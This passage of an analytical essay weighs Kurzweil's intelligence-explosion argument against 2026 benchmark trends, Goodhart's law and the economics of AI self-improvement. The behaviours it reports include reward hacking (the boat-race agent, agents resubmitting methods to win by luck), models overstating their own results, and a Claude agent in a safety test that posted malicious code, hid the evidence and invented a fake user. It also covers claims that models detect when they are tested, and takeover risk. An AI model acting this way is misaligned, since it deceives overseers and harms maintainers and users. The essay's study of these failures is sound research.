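fits the known results as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50 percent. If a is 1, a model one unit above it should score 73 percent, and a model two units above it 88 percent. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they never took the same test.

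*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) scores GPT-6 Astra at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. Kelly's objection applies here, since whether Astra or Fable is better depends on the work. Newer versions of both, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, now lead the index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, neither met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

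The zero of the index is arbitrary. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then at 150 after changing the scale. It is therefore meaningless to say that GPT-6 Astra, with its 166, is 11 percent more capable, and the index has no doubling time. It can at most show whether progress is speeding up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a METR report on Anthropic, which uses its own version of the index. On that version, capability rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. This comparison is valid only if a point represents the same amount of capability in both years, and the formula makes points equal only by giving every benchmark the same shape of curve. The METR researchers had other evidence of the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits most of it.

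Epoch AI's index rises by a few points at a time while METR's time horizon doubles every few months, yet the formulas behind them are nearly the same. If we take the logarithm of h as a system's capability and the logarithm of t as a task's difficulty, METR's formula turns into Epoch AI's. Steady growth in the index and exponential growth in hours can therefore describe the same progress. Walsh called his point about logarithms a quibble, but whether the best current data look like an explosion depends on it.

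There are reasons to prefer either scale. Employers pay for work by the hour, so hours are a natural unit for how much work an AI could take over, but they give odd results as a unit of intelligence. Each doubling adds as many hours as all earlier progress, so AI would have gained as much intelligence in under four months of 2026 as in all its earlier history.

These measurements give Kurzweil's argument some support. Kelly could say that only the inputs to AI were growing exponentially, but that is no longer true. The time horizon is a trend in what machines can do, and it allows testable forecasts. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then by about mid-2028 AI will complete well-specified software tasks that take a person a working year. But this trend doesn't follow from Kurzweil's hardware curve, which rises far more slowly, and it begins twenty years after he first predicted 2029.

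METR's measure of task length does not give a meaning to "a billion times more intelligent". A billionfold increase in task length is thirty doublings, which would take nine years at the current pace. An AI would then have a 50% chance of completing a task that would take one person 20 million working years. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a million separate jobs of 20 years each would not qualify. It is hard to think of a task that would qualify, and nobody could time a person doing it.

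## What AI systems are trained and tested to do, and what is wanted of them

Kurzweil treats cheaper computing as progress towards intelligence. But developers train a system to improve a number that a computer can calculate, because they can't train it directly to be intelligent. Extra computation improves that number further, and how useful the improvement is depends on how closely the number tracks what people want.

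### The numbers that training improves

A language model first learns to predict text, and scaling laws describe how its prediction error falls as computation grows. But most users want true and useful answers, and the most likely continuation of a text can be neither. If most people who write about knuckle cracking warn that it causes arthritis, a model lowers its error by predicting the warning, whether or not it is correct.

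Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, which makes a model's high-scoring attempts at a task more likely. The score, called the reward, comes from a program, a person or another model.

A program can check a model's answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the known one, and can check a model's code by running it on test cases. No program can check a summary this way, so developers rely on people's opinions. For OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), researchers showed people pairs of summaries and asked which was better. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then trained the summariser to get high scores from it. People preferred the summariser's output to that of models ten times as large that had learned only by imitating human examples.

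The researchers wanted good summaries, but they rewarded summaries according to a network's prediction of what people would prefer. Every such score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what is wanted. Benchmarks are proxies too. Even if developers exclude a benchmark's questions from training, they can use its scores to decide which methods to keep.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. People now call this Goodhart's law and usually shorten it to say that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

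OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. AI researchers call this reward hacking. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes it as scoring highly without solving the task in the intended way.

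The boat's score was a poor proxy from the start. A proxy can also work well for a while and then fail. Suppose a model answers a question n times, and a grader picks the answer with the highest score. Each answer has

- a 50 percent chance of being right, which earns 1 point
- a 49 percent chance of being wrong, which earns nothing
- a 1 percent chance of being wrong in a way that the grader mistakes for brilliance, which earns 2 points.

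The chosen answer is right if at least one attempt is right and none exploits the grader's mistake. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

| Attempts | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 50% |
| 6 | 1.04 | 93% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 90% |
| 100 | 1.63 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | under 0.01% |

The grader's score keeps rising with more attempts, but the chance of a right answer peaks at six. Beyond six, the extra computation mostly produces wrong answers that the grader scores too highly, so it no longer gives people more of what they want. Someone who saw only the scores would not notice the change.

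A better grader delays the decline. If only one answer in 10,000 exploits the grader's mistake, the chosen answer is right 90 percent of the time after 1,000 attempts, but only 37 percent of the time after 10,000. If the grader never makes this mistake, ten attempts give a 99.9 percent chance of a right answer, and more attempts raise that chance further.

Real training is more complicated, but OpenAI saw much the same pattern with its summaries. As training kept raising the reward model's score, people liked the summaries more at first, then less.

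### How fast checkable goals have fallen

AI has recently improved very quickly on tests with reliable graders.

| Test | Early best score | Later best score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95.8% (November 2026) | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 100% (November 2026) | 8 months |
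| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (November 2026) | 8 months |

ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are successors to François Chollet's ARC puzzles. When *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) appeared, OpenAI's o3 solved 3 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a score the paper treats as noise. By December 2025 the best commercial model solved 37.6 percent, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the controls and the goal themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people, so a system that solves a game by long trial and error gets little credit. On ARC Prize's results page, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 8 percent in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent two weeks later.

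In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapted one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The standard setup is the same for every developer's model, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. So the gap comes from how the system manages its memory. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to succeed on the standard setup too.

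This result matters for Chollet's definition of intelligence, which depends on how little experience a system needs to learn something new. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems. But on the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. However, the count includes only experience inside the game, not the enormous amount of training Astra had beforehand. ARC Prize also declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

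FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. GPT-5 Pro solved 13 percent of the problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 percent (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). GPT-6 Astra then scored 97.6 percent on a revised version.

There is little sign that OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage on the benchmark, although OpenAI funded it and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25 percent of the others. According to Vellum, an AI software company, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 percent on the revised version of the benchmark.

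FrontierMath is a proxy for the ability to do new mathematics, and events in 2026 suggest it was a good one. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean was ready the next day. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, both with Lean versions, of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s.

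Every step in a Lean proof is explicit, so a program can check it against the rules of logic. The program rejects a proof that contains a mistake, however persuasive, which brings Lean close to the example's grader that never makes a mistake. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

### Solving problems and understanding them

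A solution to a famous mathematical problem used to be good evidence of new insight, because people could rarely find one without developing new methods. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, warned that a solution could now come without new insight. They accepted that AI can solve major problems. Gans (2026) reported in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems that same week. But the medalists called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and said that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

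According to the declaration, mathematicians normally follow up a solution by giving talks about it, simplifying the argument and connecting it with other ideas, until a graduate student can learn it from a textbook. When a company announces a solution in a rush, it often leaves no time to isolate the new methods or credit the earlier work. Supervisors also often give students problems mainly to develop their skills, and the medallists worry that students lose this practice when a machine supplies the answer.

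The idea that mathematicians produce understanding is older than these AI systems. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994, "What we are producing is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). More than 7,000 people signed the medallists' declaration within a week.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, agrees that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. When he was about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he found a pattern in the differences between successive powers that later helped him understand a whole topic. Still, he thinks mathematicians differ in what they want. Some solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding so that they can solve problems, and he did not want to tell the second group that their attitude was wrong.

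Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, questioned the goal in another way, arguing in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, for example, even though it fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. That is a fair reply to anyone who says one person must be able to understand every part of a proof. But people worked out each part of that classification, and the medallists fear that nobody will do this for large numbers of machine-made proofs.

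Gowers's disagreement with the signatories is harder to deal with, because they all know as much about mathematics as anyone and still disagree about what it is for. A developer who wanted to reward a model for mathematical progress would have to choose between their views, and more computation would not help them choose. The developer could partly test understanding, for instance by seeing whether students who have read a new proof can use its method on a different problem. But this would take far longer than checking the proof in Lean, and it would still be a proxy for understanding.

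### Safety research with and without a score

In August 2026, two groups that included Anthropic researchers tested AI on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One group used benchmarks to define success, while the other relied on experts' opinions.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, revealing private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks.

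The researchers took precautions against Goodhart's law. For each benchmark, they calculated the fraction by which each method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, and they combined these fractions with a geometric mean. With three benchmarks, a method that closed 90 percent of one gap and none of the other two would have an ordinary average of 30 percent but a geometric mean of zero. They also hid one benchmark from the agents, rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and used another model to look for forbidden shortcuts.

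The leading methods beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and helped in almost all the simulated conversations used as a final test. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods, and their proposals covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat it as a direct contest.

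A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

Starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results. The agents got a fairly reliable score after every half-hour of training, so they could find a good direction by trial and error and had less need to judge in advance which ideas were promising.

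*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that kind of judgment. Claude wrote proposals for safety research, and experienced researchers rated them, discussed their disagreements and rated them again. Before the discussions, their estimated agreement on which of two proposals was better was 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Discussing the disagreements and dropping ratings the researchers were unsure of raised this to 68 percent. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs with a clear difference in score, and estimated agreement on those was 77 percent.

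In 60 percent of the pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance in the same month that it reached 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done no better than guessing. However, it scored 69 percent on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong also objected that the raters had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models had few tokens, too little for either to form a considered opinion.

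*IdeaTaste* (2026), a much larger test, also found AI weak at judging research. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote based on work published up to 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as people but rarely the same concrete approach. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI found that the AI proposals fell short least in presentation and most in their chance of success. Presentation is quicker to judge, since finding out whether an idea works requires an experiment.

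### Christiano's warning

This difference matters if people train AI to do research that they can't easily check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that such research could contain systematic errors and still convince both people and AI agents, who would then wrongly believe a new system was safe. This could happen even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone, because rewarding work that convinces people trains AI to produce more convincing work, whether or not it is more accurate.

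Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human ratings when he worked at OpenAI, has a broader version of this worry. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that he and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned in November that AI systems learn to get a high score, which is different from learning to help people. Christiano gave the example of a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by Britain's AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub and hid the evidence from the project's maintainer. It then invented a second user to argue that its request was reasonable.

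More testing may not reveal such behaviour. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust to what the evaluator seems to be looking for. If so, a good test result is weaker evidence of what a system will do outside the test.

Christiano sees a high risk that within three years AI systems will pursue their own goals and people will be unable to stop them. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview on Patel's podcast, Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence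 under control.

Better graders might help only for a time. In the worked example, a grader that made one-hundredth as many mistakes allowed about a hundred times as many attempts before the answers became equally bad. If the number of attempts grew fivefold a year, as training computation has, the benefit would last less than three years.

Good evidence shows that AI systems exploit their rewards, but it doesn't establish Christiano's probability. The boat in the lagoon and the agents that resubmitted old methods exploited a score within one task. To take control from people, a system would need goals that extended well beyond the task and much greater abilities. The measured rates of cheating don't show how often training will produce such a system.

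### Is progress fastest where success can be checked?

The evidence so far suggests that it is. The two studies of safety research are especially useful to compare because they come from the same field and month. Agents made steady progress when they could measure their success, while models asked to choose between proposals did little better than chance. We can also compare GPT-6.2 Astra's results on TASTE and ARC-AGI-3.

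But the comparison is biased, because researchers can observe rapid progress only where they have a test. Abilities that nobody measures might be improving just as fast. And when experts agree on only 77 percent of pairs, some of a model's apparent mistakes may come from unreliable labels.

Checking also has to be quick. The agents in the alignment study could score about 150 methods for each failure because training with each method took half an hour. If it had taken a week, five agents would have needed 30 weeks. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an AI works on a task for days.

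Some evidence points the other way. Abilities that developers train with a score often carry over to tasks without one. OpenAI's summariser learned from Reddit posts, but it also wrote good summaries of news articles without further training. The methods from the alignment study worked on a benchmark that was new to the agents.

It is less clear whether judgment improves in the same way. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) compared 11 models' scores for judgment on long tasks with their scores on a standard programming test. Models that programmed better also tended to judge better, but the correlation could be anywhere from almost zero (0.04) to very strong (0.89). GPT-5.5 ranked eighth in programming and second in judgment. On TASTE, meanwhile, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at other work.

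Vague goals can also become measurable. Nobody had a formula for a good summary, but OpenAI collected people's preferences and used them to train a model to write better ones. Researchers are now trying to do the same for research taste, the ability to choose good problems and methods. Between August and November 2026, TASTE, The Tasteful Agent, IdeaTaste, *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) and *TasteVal* (2026) offered ways to measure it.

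These tests don't all measure the same thing, though. SciTaste-Bench combines seven measures of a paper into one index and gives them the same weights in physics, medicine and finance. IdeaTaste gives credit for matching what people went on to publish, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would count as a miss. In practice, its experts gave their lowest ratings to the proposals that matched no human paper. An earlier test, *TastyBench*, used how quickly a paper collects citations, which its developers suspected was a flawed proxy. If AI companies start to train models on any of these scores, the scores will probably rise quickly, and researchers will then have to find out whether the models' taste has improved too.

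### What the growth is progress towards

Exponential growth in the computation available for training does not by itself show that AI is making exponential progress towards intelligence. Training uses that computation to improve scores on the tasks that developers choose. Whether better scores bring a machine closer to what people mean by intelligence depends on the tasks and on how well the graders work. In the worked example, going from one attempt to six raised the chance of a right answer from 50 to 93 percent. Going from ten to 1,000 also used more computation, but it reduced the chance from 90 percent to almost nothing.

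A rapid rise in test scores is not exponential progress either. On the adapted setup, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 percent to 100 percent in eight months. It cannot go higher, so the test no longer shows how fast the best models are improving. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, for which nobody can list the right answers in advance.

Kurzweil now expects machines to match experts in thousands of fields by 2029. Computers can check much of the work of some experts, such as mathematicians and programmers. For others, such as teachers, judges and diplomats, success may take years to show, and colleagues may disagree about what it is. The results of 2026 are strong evidence that AI can quickly reach expert level in work that computers can check. To predict when it will reach that level in other work, a forecaster would have to know how far improvement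 on checkable tasks carries over, and a correlation somewhere between 0.04 and 0.89 gives little indication of that.

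## From human-level machines to an intelligence explosion

Kurzweil's fifth premise is that machines past the human level improve themselves, and that their intelligence then increases rapidly. Better machines can do more AI research, but the remaining improvements may be harder to find. Whether the premise holds depends on which effect is stronger.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. He thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first such machine.

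His definition guarantees that the first ultraintelligent machine is a better designer than we are, but it leaves open how much better the next machine would be and how long it would take to build. If each machine were only slightly better than the last and took ten times as much work, the chain could continue forever without an explosion.

Chalmers supplied more of the steps in 2010. He used "AI" for a machine at the human level, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises, each with an exception for disasters or a decision to stop:

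1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.

For the second premise, Chalmers argues that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, so improving the method should produce AI+. For the third, he reasons that AI+ is better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine better than itself, which can then do the same.

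Many small steps add up to AI++ only if the steps don't shrink too fast. Chalmers therefore assumes that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines, which he calls the proportionality thesis. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations. But if the first gain is 10 percent and each later gain is half the previous one, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

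Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was small, but Turing helped produce the computer and the average person produced nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and design ability differ. The first objection is more serious, because one example can't show that a ratio holds over 73 generations.

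### Kurzweil's slower version

Kurzweil leaves 16 years between human-level machines and the Singularity. In the 2005 book he accepts the logic of runaway AI but disputes the timing. He imagines asking a hundred people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. Despite having human-level intelligence themselves, they wouldn't get far, even if they could think faster and remember more. A hundred scientists and engineers might get further. Kurzweil compares a machine that has just passed the Turing test to the shoppers, and expects machines to spend the years after 2029 acquiring the engineers' skills.

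Other writers expect a much more sudden increase in intelligence than Kurzweil does. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months, whereas Kurzweil's exponential growth never becomes infinite.

He also disagrees with Good about who will design new technology. Good called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, because machines would make the rest. Kurzweil expects people to stay involved by connecting their brains to computers. But that requires surgery, clinical trials and willing patients, none of which speeds up just because computing gets cheaper. If machines could improve themselves in weeks without human help, AI companies would have little reason to wait for people to connect their brains. The merger Kurzweil expects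 therefore depends on machines improving themselves slowly enough for people to keep up.

### Reasons to expect slower growth

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt the growth that is supposed to follow once machines reach the human level.

He starts by arguing that anyone who predicts intelligence will grow by several powers of ten needs strong evidence, because few things grow that fast for that long. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a 1960 model projected an infinite population in 2026.

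His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

The third is bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The fourth is that resources and physical laws limit growth, as they limit how small transistors can get.

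Thorstad's fifth reason is that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear growth in performance. Besides chess, he cites a survey that found this pattern in Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. He invited defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a plausible measure that had grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, is now a good candidate, so this reason is somewhat weaker than when he wrote. But the steady trend in time horizons comes from years when computing and budgets also grew rapidly, so it doesn't show how much AI could improve itself without that growth.

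Walsh states the point about diminishing returns mathematically. If the first generation improves intelligence by half, the next by a quarter, the next by an eighth and so on, infinitely many generations will only double it. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) replies that diminishing gains can still add up to infinity, as gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do.

That is correct, but the improvements add up very slowly. Three improvements double the starting value, but a tenfold increase takes more than 12,000, or about a thousand years at one generation a month. Yampolskiy's series amounts to an explosion only if machines produce each new generation much faster than the last.

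Walsh also argues that intelligence may have limits, and that we have no reason to think they are far above human level. Yampolskiy answers that the limits may be too far away to matter. Neither has evidence about where the limits are. Yampolskiy is more convincing on the related question of problems that no computer can solve, because a machine could leave all of them unsolved and still be far more capable than people.

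Walsh's strongest argument is that doing a task well is different from improving one's ability to do it. In 2016 he could say that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had not improved itself, and that people had made every advance in its algorithms. Yampolskiy replied that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at AI research. That is true by definition, as in Good's argument, but it doesn't show how much further improvement is possible.

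Machines have since started to contribute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1 percent. So AI can improve AI, and the question is how much each improvement helps with the next.

### What Moore's law implies

Thorstad cites a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity in the chip industry fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 as ideas became harder to find. Companies kept Moore's law going by putting about 18 times as much research effort into it.

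How strongly this counts against an explosion depends on who does the research. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. If computers had been doing the research, and the number of artificial researchers had grown in step with transistors, research effort would also have grown about three-million-fold, when 18-fold was enough to keep progress steady.

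In the growth equation dx/dt = k · x^p, p determines whether growth slows or speeds up. With a fixed research staff, p would be about 0.8 on Bloom and colleagues' figures. If research effort grew in proportion to x, p would rise to about 1.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
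| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.8 | 43% shorter | 2.34 years | 2.35 years |

Thorstad says that ideas get harder to find because of the problem itself, whoever is working on it. He is right, but progress also depends on the number of researchers, and artificial researchers could multiply much faster than people.

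The value of 1.8 is very favorable to an explosion, though, because it rests on the assumptions that computers can do all the research, that a thousand times as many researchers make a thousand times as much progress, and that factories and laboratory tests speed up as well. A chip factory takes years to build, so most recent work on self-improvement is about software, which a company can change without building anything.

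### The returns to AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure progress in software by algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as a given level of performance takes less computation to reach. If efficiency doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half the computation. New improvements depend on research effort, R, and on how much developers have already improved:

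dA/dt = R^λ · A^φ

If λ is below 1, doubling the research effort less than doubles the pace, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises unless research effort grows too. The returns to research effort are

r = λ / (1 − φ)

When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. By the same measure, r was about 5 for Moore's law.

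Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A. The equation becomes dA/dt = k · A^(λ+φ), and p is λ + φ. With φ below 1, p is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, and progress then speeds up by itself. If r is below 1, progress slows down, even though AI has replaced every human researcher. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong, because full automation doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion.

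Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1, which is the boundary. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled every year, and so have the research staff and computing power that companies use to improve it.

People still do much of the research, however, so a gain in efficiency doesn't yet raise research effort proportionally. The researchers therefore ask how much research effort increases as AI improves, and they measure AI's improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Raising a model's score by one point takes about 15 percent more algorithmic efficiency. If r is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration when each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

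To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. There was no clear evidence that the older model made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold; reaching it would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

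The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people judging their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. But two other uncertainties could put the true figure above the threshold. The 9 percent is an average, and recent models probably add more per point than early ones. If productivity rose from two to four times the original level over the last four of those points, each point added about 19 percent.

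The estimate of r is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent they calculated. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun, but this depends on numbers that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They don't rule it out for the near future.

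### Whether computation holds research back

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a company added a million artificial researchers but no chips for experiments, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace extra computation. Using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the companies changed their mix of computing and staff as computing became cheaper relative to wages. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of computation, for instance by designing better experiments, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds them back.

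They got opposite answers from two models. In the first, research depends on the total amount of computation, and σ is 2.58. In the second, it depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its latest AI models. Those AI models have grown so fast that each experiment has become more expensive, even though computation has become cheaper. In this model σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more researchers don't help unless there are also more experiments.

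If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible when λ + φ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, φ alone must be above 1. That would mean even a fixed team of people could produce runaway growth, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. That assumption also keeps the number of large experiments constant, which is a serious weakness because the model is about large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, in which experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing and final training runs only 10 percent.

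Even if AI can replace researchers in some tasks, the remaining tasks may limit progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that depend on one another. In this model, progress in AI yields more research per unit of computation and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The model leaves out shortages of computation for experiments, so it describes when AI could replace human thinking but can't show whether that would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

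Some gains also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these use half of the chip's capacity, no researcher can make them more than twice as fast. AI could speed up such work enormously, but the resulting growth spurt would end once the slowest parts of the process were ones that AI can't improve.

### Experiments with AI researchers

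Companies already delegate some of this work to their models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how one model carried out the later stages of another's training from a fairly vague instruction. However, OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

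Independent researchers have tested whether AI can also come up with the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human technique, and they ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method produced 15 percent of the human technique's gain, and Fable 5's produced 2 percent. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up.

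Two newer models did better but still didn't fully match the technique. Both had already learned about it in training, so their results show little about whether they can discover something new. The experiment also used only one human invention, and another might have been easier or harder to match.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a broader task. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about language models' personas and one about detecting when data in tables has changed. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

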